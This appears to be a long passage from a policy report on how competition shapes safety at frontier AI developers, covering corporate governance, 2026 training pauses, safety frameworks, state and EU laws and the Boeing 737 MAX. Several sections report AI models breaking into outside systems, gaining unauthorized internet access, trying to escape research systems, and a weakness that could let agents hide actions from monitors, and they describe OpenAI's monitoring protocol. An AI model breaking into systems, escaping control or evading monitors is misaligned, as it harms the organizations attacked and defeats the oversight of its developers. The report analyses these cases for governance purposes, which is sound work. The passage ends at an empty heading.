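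On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft found out minutes before the public did. By Monday it had offered Altman a job and said it would hire any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

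OpenAI's directors had all the legal power they needed but still lost. Investors couldn't vote them out, but Microsoft could hire the staff, and the staff owned shares that would be worth far less if the company fell apart. A navy crew, by contrast, can't quickly leave for a competitor. This suggests that voting rules protect a company from investors only as long as its employees and funders are willing to stay.

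Altman's dismissal from OpenAI was an imperfect test of whether a board can put safety ahead of profit. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded in 2024 that a breakdown in trust caused it, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures. The board also told employees very little about its reasons, and might have kept more of their support if it had explained them.

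### OpenAI's foundation since 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and removed the caps on investors' returns. The directors of an ordinary American company are expected to serve its shareholders. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are registered, the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose written into its charter.

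The balancing duty legally protects directors who choose caution over profit, but it doesn't require them to do so. Only shareholders with large enough holdings can sue to enforce it, so members of the public who think the company is reckless can't. A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. Musk's xAI started as one in 2023 and had dropped the designation by May 2024.

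OpenAI has a second layer of protection. The original non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the company's directors and can remove them at any time. One of its committees can stop the release of a model. Under an agreement with Delaware's attorney general, directors deciding questions of safety and security must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This requirement is stronger than the general duty to balance the two.

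But nearly the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began, so the foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves. The foundation also received about 26 per cent of the company. If it still held that share, its stake would be worth about $325 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, and a delay that lowered the company's value by 1 per cent would cost the foundation more than $3 billion. The foundation could spend that money on good causes, so its conflict of interest can't easily be put down to greed.

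### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to avoid this conflict by giving power to people with no financial stake. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that pays nothing but lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board, currently four of seven directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't itself dismiss the chief executive. It would have to choose directors willing to do so.

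The seven founders jointly control another special share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, so they could outvote someone who bought every share on the public market. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with the arrangements at other technology companies. Zuckerberg has controlled Meta this way for years, which shows that a founder with most of the votes can ignore investors, but doesn't show that he will use that freedom for safety.

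The founders and employees together may also be able to overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the documents. He says the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. When most of the founders have gone, their special share will disappear, and directors will serve staggered three-year terms. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that companies once used such terms to make hostile takeovers harder.

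Anthropic's protection from investors depends mainly on its founders for now. Based on the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at the price of the share sale. All seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which may make the share price matter less to them. Nobody has yet tested the trust in a dispute like OpenAI's, and employees with valuable shares could threaten to leave Anthropic, as OpenAI's did.

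### Google DeepMind's rich parent

Google DeepMind doesn't need to raise money from investors, since Alphabet's other businesses, mostly advertising, pay for its work. Of the five developers, it is funded most like an exemplar. Like an aircraft carrier, it receives a budget from a much larger organization, which would survive if DeepMind had a bad year.

DeepMind has no independent legal protection. Google bought it in 2014, and DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more autonomy. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group to speed up its work.

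Alphabet made a profit of about $60 billion in 2022, but it still hurried when a rival threatened its search business. *Bloomberg* reported that employees who tested Google's chatbot Bard before its release in 2023 had urged the company not to launch it, and that a manager had overruled an assessment that it wasn't ready. When Bard made a factual error in an advertisement, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. A rich parent company can keep a laboratory from running out of money, but it may pass on competitive pressure when its own income is at risk.

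Google has one unusual reason to be patient, which is that it owns a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the price of the share sale, so it gains if that rival succeeds. SpaceX will also earn billions from renting computers to Anthropic. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams take fewer risks when they mind losing to each other less. But Google would probably still prefer to win, and there is no evidence yet that shared investments have made these companies more careful.

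### What changes on the stock market?

Anthropic's shares sold for $83 each in its IPO, opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They later fell below $83, but by 3 December they were 45 per cent above it. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares promised to employees, so a 10 per cent change in that price changes its value by about $150 billion, which is more than all the cash it had in September.

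Outside shareholders can't replace Anthropic's board, so they can't directly punish it for a bad quarter, but they can sell their shares. A falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces what employees earn from their shares. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day, and most existing shareholders can sell the rest within 180 days. Analysts will also publish forecasts, and Caskey and Ozel found more injuries at ordinary companies that only just met analysts' forecasts.

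A listing may help safety in other ways. The share sale gave Anthropic a lot of money it never has to repay, and the law now makes it publish regular accounts and describe its risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the risks took up nearly a third of the filing. La Porte thought outside watchers needed credible, current information. A listed company has to give them some, although investors mostly want to know what could lower the share price.

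The period just before a listing may be riskier than the period after it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI has postponed its listing to the first half of 2027. The company is under pressure to improve its finances first, so it has a reason to make its results for the next few months look as good as possible, as a fund does when preparing to resell a hospital.

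### Could they afford to wait?

OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.2 gives a rough idea of what falling behind costs. Sales surged after GPT-6 came out in September. Hindustan Times reports that they then stalled, largely because GPT-6.2 disappointed customers. At the end of November, annualized revenue was $50 billion, nearly 20 per cent (about $12 billion) below the company's internal forecast.

If delaying a model cost as much as releasing a disappointing one, a six-month delay would cost OpenAI about $6 billion, less than 5 per cent of the money it had in September. PG&E could not have shut down both of its reactors for six months as easily. On this reading, the developers have more financial slack than any utility had and could use it to delay releases for testing whenever they chose.

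On the other reading, investors are paying for OpenAI's future growth and will keep paying only if they expect it to stay near the front. They value it at 25 times its annualized revenue, while they usually value a utility at two or three times its revenue. This autumn OpenAI lowered the valuation it was seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion because investors showed less interest than it had hoped. The $150 billion reduction is 25 times the lost sales in the example. The weak model explains only part of the reduction, because investors had become nervous about AI companies in general. But a company that expects to need their money again has good reason to fear such a fall.

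Both readings are partly right. The developers can pay for more testers, more computers and several months of lost sales. They are much less sure of getting their customers, staff and investors back afterwards, and a company with $750 billion of bills to pay needs all three. A developer therefore takes a large risk if it waits alone, even with $130 billion in the bank. If its rivals had to wait too, it would lose some sales but keep its market position, and could easily afford the delay.

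## Have AI developers held back when rivals did not?

AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had broken into other organizations' computer systems during tests, so in 2026 several developers had to decide whether to risk slowing down alone, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

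### Promises that depend on competitors

The leading developers each publish a safety framework, a policy stating which model capabilities require which safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that once a dangerous system is available, one company's extra precautions protect the public less. OpenAI said it would announce any such change, satisfy itself that the overall risk would not rise much, and keep stronger safeguards than the rival. But it could meet the last condition by being only slightly more careful than a reckless rival, so its standards could still fall a long way.

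Anthropic used to promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and its new policy does not commit it to pausing when it lacks a significant lead. It argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and everyone may be less safe.

This reasoning is coherent. In the race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a rival's catastrophe also hurts a firm that has dropped out, so dropping out can leave the firm worse off. But every developer, including the least careful, can make the same argument. The exception may also apply most of the time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in November that American frontier developers are "rarely more than a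 few months apart". Unless a few months counts as a significant lead, the policy would seldom oblige Anthropic to pause.

### What developers stopped in 2026

Both companies nevertheless held back several times in 2026. Some pauses affected pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Others affected reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the developer rewards the model for good results on tasks. The table covers the main cases up to early December.

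| When | What stopped | How long | What prompted it | Apparent cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic's release of its Mythos model | About four months | The model's ability to find and exploit hidden security flaws | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account |
| July and August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | A break-in by its models, and signs that its next model, Astra, was dangerously good at hacking | Research delays, and permanent monitoring costs |
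| August | Anthropic's outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Break-ins by its models at three organizations | Unclear |
| By mid-September | Meta's release of a Muse model | Unclear | Safety and security concerns, according to Mark Zuckerberg | Unclear |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI's training of its most capable models, and their use inside the company with software tools | 11 days | A research model's unauthorized internet access | 11 days of research |
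| 28 September | OpenAI's planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | Unauthorized behaviour in internal tests | A few weeks without a new model to sell |
| November to at least January | Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A decision to require better security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend | Part of six weeks' progress, and the work of over 100 engineers |

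Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company immediately stopped models in its research computers from doing any work that involved running code or tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customer products continued, so the pause delayed future models without interrupting sales of existing ones.

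OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of its models. Before July, it concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor some training and tests that involved tools. Automated monitors now watch all such work by its more capable models. If a monitor raises a serious alarm and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the work. This gives staff authority similar to an air traffic controller's authority to close a sector of airspace.

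OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it checks. The Berkeley group found this kind of redundancy on aircraft carriers, and OpenAI has to pay for it every day, even when nothing goes wrong. The monitoring suggests more strongly than a two-week pause does that a company with rivals can pay for lasting precautions, provided that OpenAI keeps the monitors running when computing power is scarce.

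### What happened after September?

KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that the September pause was OpenAI's second in three months. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training on 1 October.

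OpenAI wanted to resume and decided for itself that it could, without outside confirmation that it was safe. On 22 October the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported more weaknesses, which they had found in a trial review earlier in the year. One of these weaknesses could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed everything that affected its safeguards in use, but The Straits Times reported that they had not verified the fixes.

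By then OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned.

The day after releasing GPT-6.2, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now requires stronger evidence of safe behaviour throughout training and that this slows its releases. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a general halt, but employees of both told Axios that some unreleased models had become harder to control and might never reach the public, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Keeping a model private would lose the developer some sales but not remove all the danger, because its staff could still use the model, including to build the next one.

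Anthropic's delay was still in force in early December. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of engineers to safety and related work, was moving more than 100 others, and planned to wait longer if its precautions were not good enough by January. It had also suspended the general release of new frontier models, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*.

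UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out that smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time. A developer that is three months ahead and stops for six weeks while its rivals continue would lose half its lead. If smaller projects make up a third of the lost time, it would lose four weeks, about a third of its lead.

The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, by Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original date or the new one. It also points out that Anthropic released two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But Tech Trenches accepts that the company did postpone something, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences. Outsiders still have to trust Anthropic about how much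 work the delay held up.

### Were rivals still moving?

In August OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back some training, so neither gave the other much of an advantage. Their later pauses overlapped less. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI stopped training for the second time, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November while Anthropic was postponing its pretraining. Google also seems to have kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile commentary and not a strong source, counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

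These dates are evidence against the idea that developers stop only when their rivals do. But a release comes after months of work, so its date doesn't show what the company was training that week. Google could have been releasing finished models while delaying the next ones, although there is no sign that it was.

Mythos is the clearest case of a developer holding back a model when its rivals did not. Anthropic began withholding it in February, months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Meta released a new model in April. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting, according to Tech Trenches. If he is right about the lead, the decision fits the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team that is further ahead can take more precautions. The decision is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would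 do if it were level with its rivals or behind them, and Amodei's account is the only evidence of what it lost by waiting.

### Did they stop only after harm?

OpenAI's two training pauses and Anthropic's suspension in August all followed incidents. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 before its public release because of what its own researchers had found, and Anthropic says that no incident prompted its November delay. But both of these decisions came after a summer of break-ins, and the companies might have been less cautious if the break-ins had not happened.

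Organizations protected from competition also learn from accidents. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) quote the aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood" and add that organizations often adopt such precautions only after a disaster. So stopping after harm isn't unique to companies with competitors. But it doesn't meet the Berkeley group's original definition, under which a high-reliability organization can't rely on trial and error to learn.

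A more serious problem is that some of the break-ins went unnoticed or undisclosed for months. Anthropic's dated back to April, but the company announced them on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, once its staff had reviewed 141,000 test runs. Google's happened in May, and KTVU reports that the company disclosed them in September after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. The 2026 record is fairly good evidence that developers can stop when both they and the public know about a danger, but it is much less reassuring about dangers that remain undiscovered or undisclosed in a company's own records.

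### Are developers getting used to danger?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of Challenger and identified a process she called the normalization of deviance. An organization breaks a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions its members regard the practice as normal, even if nobody is dishonest. NASA's engineers saw damage to the seals on flight after flight, and each safe return made the next launch easier to approve.

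Barkett and colleagues argue that four causes of this drift are present at AI developers. The first is production pressure. The second is false assurance from earlier successes, as people relax about the next model after one passes its tests and causes no trouble. The third is divisions within the company, which keep warnings from reaching the people who could act on them. The fourth is weak outside oversight, since developers write their own safety frameworks, run the tests and decide whether they have passed. Anthropic's late discovery of its break-ins fits the third cause, because the evidence had been in its records for months.

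Barkett and colleagues offer weak evidence that AI developers are drifting. Their paper applies a theory to public reports and has no new data from inside any developer. They cite a review of 33 studies that found the same kind of drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail, which makes the theory more plausible, but this evidence comes from other industries. They also admit that resignations by safety researchers and repeated policy changes are consistent with drift but do not prove it, because both could equally come from organizations that are learning under difficult conditions.

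They propose distinguishing learning from drift by looking at what preceded each policy change. A company that is learning would tighten its rules after new information about safety, while one that is drifting would loosen them after competitive events and further entrench its exceptions for competition.

By this test the record is mixed. OpenAI's 2025 clause and Anthropic's 2026 policy both made promises depend more on competitors, as the theory of drift predicts. But OpenAI made its practice stricter by adding new monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its safety framework in August, partly in response to the break-in. These few changes tentatively suggest that written promises weakened under competition, while day-to-day precautions became stronger after incidents.

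The stricter precautions may not last. After the Challenger accident killed seven people, NASA stopped flying the Shuttle for 32 months, far longer than any AI developer has paused. Production pressure returned anyway, and the agency lost Columbia in 2003. OpenAI's monitors had been running for only a few months by December.

### How much caution can one company afford?

Holding back may help a developer recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "race to the top", in which a careful company attracts good staff and its rivals copy it to compete for them. When recruits join because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is plausible, since skilled researchers are scarce and many worry about safety.

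Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic must also race towards more powerful AI to stay in the lead, which encourages others to race. He adds that some job applicants may praise a practice only because they think it will help them get hired.

Investors did not seem to mind the November delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning it became news, although index funds had to buy them that day. Investors might have reacted worse to a delay of several months, particularly if a rival had released a much better model in the meantime.

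Anthropic's rule for newly trained models better indicates how much competition limits its caution. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company waits 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable, which gives people time to study the model first. Amodei wants the law to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. That probably explains much of it, though Amodei describes the 14-day rule as an experiment and says the company may lengthen it.

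## Can binding rules for every developer remove the cost of being careful?

The waiting period that Amodei wants would be a uniform binding rule, a government-enforced legal duty that applies equally to every competitor. Being careful takes a developer money and time, and supporters of such rules argue that this burden hurts mainly because rivals avoid it and pull ahead. If the law makes every rival bear it, they argue, a careful developer no longer falls behind, so all of them can be careful and still compete.

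Competition is only part of the reason organizations hurry. NASA hurried without any rivals, and if all the AI developers slowed down together, they would still have to pay for computers and satisfy investors. But much of the risk that a developer such as OpenAI takes by waiting comes from its rivals.

### How large must a penalty be?

Suppose two companies share a market worth $100 million. Being careful costs a company $10 million. A company that hurries while its rival is careful takes $20 million of the rival's sales. Each company that hurries also costs itself and its rival an average of $10 million each in accidents, because a disaster would damage the whole industry.

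| | Earnings without a rule | Earnings with an expected penalty of $25 million for hurrying |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | $40 million each | $40 million each |
| One hurries, one is careful | $60 million for the hasty company, $10 million for the careful one | $35 million for the hasty company, $10 million for the careful one |
| Both hurry | $30 million each | $5 million each |

Without a rule, a company earns $20 million more by hurrying, whatever its rival does. So both hurry and earn $30 million each, though they would earn $40 million each if both were careful.

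The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, and it has to exceed that $20 million. The fine must therefore be more than $40 million if inspectors catch half of all violations, or more than $200 million if they catch one in ten. The last column assumes a $50 million fine and a 50% chance of detection. Being careful then pays $5 million more than hurrying, so both companies are careful and neither pays the fine.

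Both also end up $10 million better off than they were without the rule. Companies may therefore ask for regulation out of self-interest. Bueno de Mesquita makes this point about AI developers in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, saying common constraints can relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals.

If a third company enters and the market grows to $150 million, a hasty company can take $20 million from each of two careful rivals. Hurrying then gains it $40 million, so the expected penalty has to be twice as large as before. Suppose the penalty is large enough, but the law doesn't cover the third company.

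| | Each of the first two companies | The third company |
|---|---|---|
| No law, and all three hurry | $20 million | $20 million |
| The law binds all three | $40 million | $40 million |
| The law binds only the first two | $10 million | $80 million |

Because the law doesn't cover the third company, the two it does cover now earn less than they would with no law, so they have good reason to lobby against it. The public is still safer, because one company is hurrying instead of three.

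A rule works as it does in the example only if it covers every serious rival and the fine for breaking it is large compared with the gain. Compliance must also be measurable, and inspectors must know enough to catch a good share of violations.

Even a rule that meets all these conditions only makes the cost of care equal for every developer. It doesn't give anyone the money, time or skill to be careful. Companies can pass a shared cost on to customers, but one that is short of cash may still cut whatever the inspector can't see. Eastern Airlines was under the same FAA rules as its competitors when it falsified maintenance records. The law also can't make developers use a reliable method of controlling very capable models until someone has invented one. A compulsory wait does provide time, and an inspector can verify it from the dates, but a developer could spend that time improving its product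 instead of testing it.

### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission.

The American laws come from the states. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) applies in full to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and report certain incidents. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) have most of the same provisions. Illinois also requires a yearly audit, the first that any American law has required of AI developers, according to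 Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A second California law, SB 813, sets up a system of independent assessors, but the office of its author, Senator McNerney, describes the system as voluntary.

| Law | Who checks | Largest fine | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | 3 per cent of the previous year's worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more | The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August |
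| California SB 53 | A state office receives reports | $1 million per violation | In force since January |
| New York RAISE Act | A new state office, which developers pay for | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor that the developer hires | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Registration starts in January 2027, audits in 2028 |
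| California SB 813 | Assessors that a state agency approves | None for declining an assessment | Starts in January 2027; the agency must act by 2028 |

The state fines are tiny compared with the developers' income. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in about $5 million an hour, enough to cover a $1 million fine in 12 minutes and a $3 million fine in 36. New York's legislature originally set the maximum fines at $10 million and $30 million, then cut both by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Even the original maximums would have made little difference to a company of this size.

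By a rough estimate, each month of delay costs OpenAI $1 billion, so skipping a month of testing would gain it that much. If it had a 50% chance of being caught, only a fine above $2 billion would deter it. A state would have to prove more than 600 violations to impose a fine that large.

The European fine comes much closer. A developer with $50 billion in revenue the year before could owe $1.5 billion, so with an even chance of getting caught, its expected penalty is $750 million. But because the fine is based on the previous year's revenue, it lags behind a fast-growing company. In 2026 Anthropic's maximum fine was 3 per cent of its 2025 revenue, or about $138 million. It took in that much about every 27 hours. If its fourth-quarter revenue matches its third-quarter revenue, its maximum fine in 2027 will be about $1.5 billion.

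Besides imposing fines, the European Commission can make a developer restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost the developer far more. This is closer to the power to close an unsafe reactor, which Hausman thought essential. The three state laws on safety frameworks give regulators no comparable power over an individual model. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to operate without filing a disclosure statement, but the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. Bad publicity after a proven violation would probably worry a developer more than any of these fines.

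### A duty that each developer writes for itself

The state laws require every large developer to have a safety framework but let each one decide how strict its own will be, which is a more serious weakness than their fines. One company could promise two months of testing and another two days, and both would comply as long as they kept their promises. The more careful company would still spend more than its rival, because the laws equalize only the cost of publishing a framework.

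The rules may even discourage ambitious promises. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so a company that promises more has more ways to break the law. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law permits changes like Anthropic's in February, when it dropped its promise to pause.

The duty to report incidents is more uniform, but it has large gaps. All three states count the loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. July's break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and began during a test, so a developer could argue that it didn't have to report a similar incident. Fortune (2026)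 reported in August that OpenAI had asked California to add rules to SB 53 and wants developers to notify any organization whose protected systems their models break into.

Still, these laws give La Porte's outside watchers information they can use. Developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which the public would otherwise rarely hear about. Illinois and New York require reports of critical incidents within 72 hours, and California within 15 days.

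The quality of inspection is uncertain. Illinois requires auditors to have expertise in the safety of frontier models and forbids payment that depends on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Under an earlier version of SB 813, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The final summary of the bill contains no such presumption, which leaves developers with less reason to volunteer for certification.

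### Boeing's own inspectors

Aircraft makers work under the kind of uniform rules that AI developers lack. Boeing and its European rival Airbus must both prove that a new aircraft meets detailed safety standards before any airline can fly it. These rules did not stop competition from contributing to the two 737 MAX crashes.

In 2011 American Airlines, for years a loyal Boeing customer, was about to order hundreds of Airbus's new fuel-efficient A320neo. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but that would have taken years longer, so it put larger engines on the 737. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically, and let it act on a reading from a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. In both 737 MAX crashes, a false reading made the software push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

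Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. That gave Boeing a reason to play down the new software's importance, and in 2021 it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that 39 per cent of those who answered an internal survey had felt undue pressure. The FAA officials who decided on pilot training didn't know that Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development.

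Delegation can be reasonable. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA, and the agency had relied on company employees for decades while flying became much safer. But delegation works only if the agency can tell when those employees are wrong or under pressure. An AI regulator will also find that hard to tell, because most of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them.

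The prospect of a large loss didn't prevent the crashes either. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX, for 20 months in America, and Boeing put its direct costs at roughly $20 billion. Its criminal fine was $244 million. A penalty deters managers only if they believe they are taking a risk, and Boeing's managers seem to have thought the aircraft was safe. So a larger fine for AI developers would do much more to prevent deliberate haste than to prevent mistakes that nobody inside has noticed.

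### OpenAI asks for rules

In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) warned California's governor that a patchwork of state laws could slow innovation without improving safety. By June 2026 OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) was proposing a federal system built on what the state laws had in common. On 9 September 2026 the company went further and called for mandatory national requirements. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that OpenAI was worried about AI speeding up its own development, and that it made the call after some of its agents had gone rogue.

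In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said OpenAI wanted Congress to require common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports from the handful of companies that build the most capable models. The company also asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Until Congress acted, it wanted states to keep passing laws, and it endorsed SB 813 and three other California bills. Lehane said OpenAI had changed its mind about some of these bills because of the recent jump in capabilities.

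The federal government has resisted binding rules. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, as the National Law Review noted. The White House preferred a nonbinding accord with six technology companies. When Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law in July 2026, he said Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass something similar because many of them were "captive to special interests", according to the Springfield Business Journal. Pritzker is a Democrat criticizing a Republican administration, and other opponents of regulation sincerely fear losing the lead to China. OpenAI still had no national rule to obey in early December.

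### Would the companies write the rules for themselves?

A company that asks for regulation may want rules that suit it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which economists call capture. PG&E, for example, privately lobbied over which judge would hear its case.

The record of the AI laws is ambiguous. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's bill and that only five legislators voted against it. But other parts of the technology industry fought the state laws. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists Anthropic as a supporter, two trade groups as opponents, and three more as opponents unless the legislature amended the bill. The large developers already published safety frameworks, so a duty to publish one required little change from them. Their support for a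 compulsory wait of two or three months would be much better evidence of good faith. Amodei has proposed such a wait, while Lehane's statement doesn't specify a length.

Rules can also favour large companies without any lobbying. If complying costs $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 1 per cent of that, while one with $50 billion spends 0.01 per cent. The states deal with this by exempting developers with less than $500 million in revenue from most duties, and Lehane wants federal law to spare start-ups too. The exemption helps competition, but it could also cover a small, well-funded company that trains a dangerous model before it earns much. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53 and said further laws might be needed. In the race models, discouraging new entrants makes the race safer, but it also leaves more power with the few companies already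 in it.

A weak rule may also last for decades and become all that anyone does. The state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that could become outdated. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection of about 30 such models by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Inspectors could soon be reading reports on ordinary models, while a more efficient training method might produce a dangerous one below the threshold. California partly addresses this by requiring a state department to recommend updated definitions every year. New York's new office can demand more reports on its own, but neither agency can set a minimum testing standard without a new law. A weak federal law could do more damage if it also barred states from going further.

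### Foreign rivals

Crowell & Moring point out that the state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the company is based. The European law works similarly. Legally, a Chinese developer with American customers has the same duties as OpenAI. But an attorney general in Illinois would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American office, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

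How much this matters depends on how far behind the foreign rival is. In the three-company example, the outsider took $20 million from each careful company and left both worse off than with no law. If its product were poorer and it took only $5 million from each, they would earn $25 million under the law instead of $20 million without it. The law leaves them better off as long as they lose less than $10 million each to the outsider. A national rule can therefore last while the foreign competitor is well behind, but it becomes harder to sustain as that competitor catches up. A government that fears another country's military use of AI may also refuse to slow its own companies, even when the rule would leave them richer. Lehane concludes that countries will need compatible standards.

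### Making developers buy insurance

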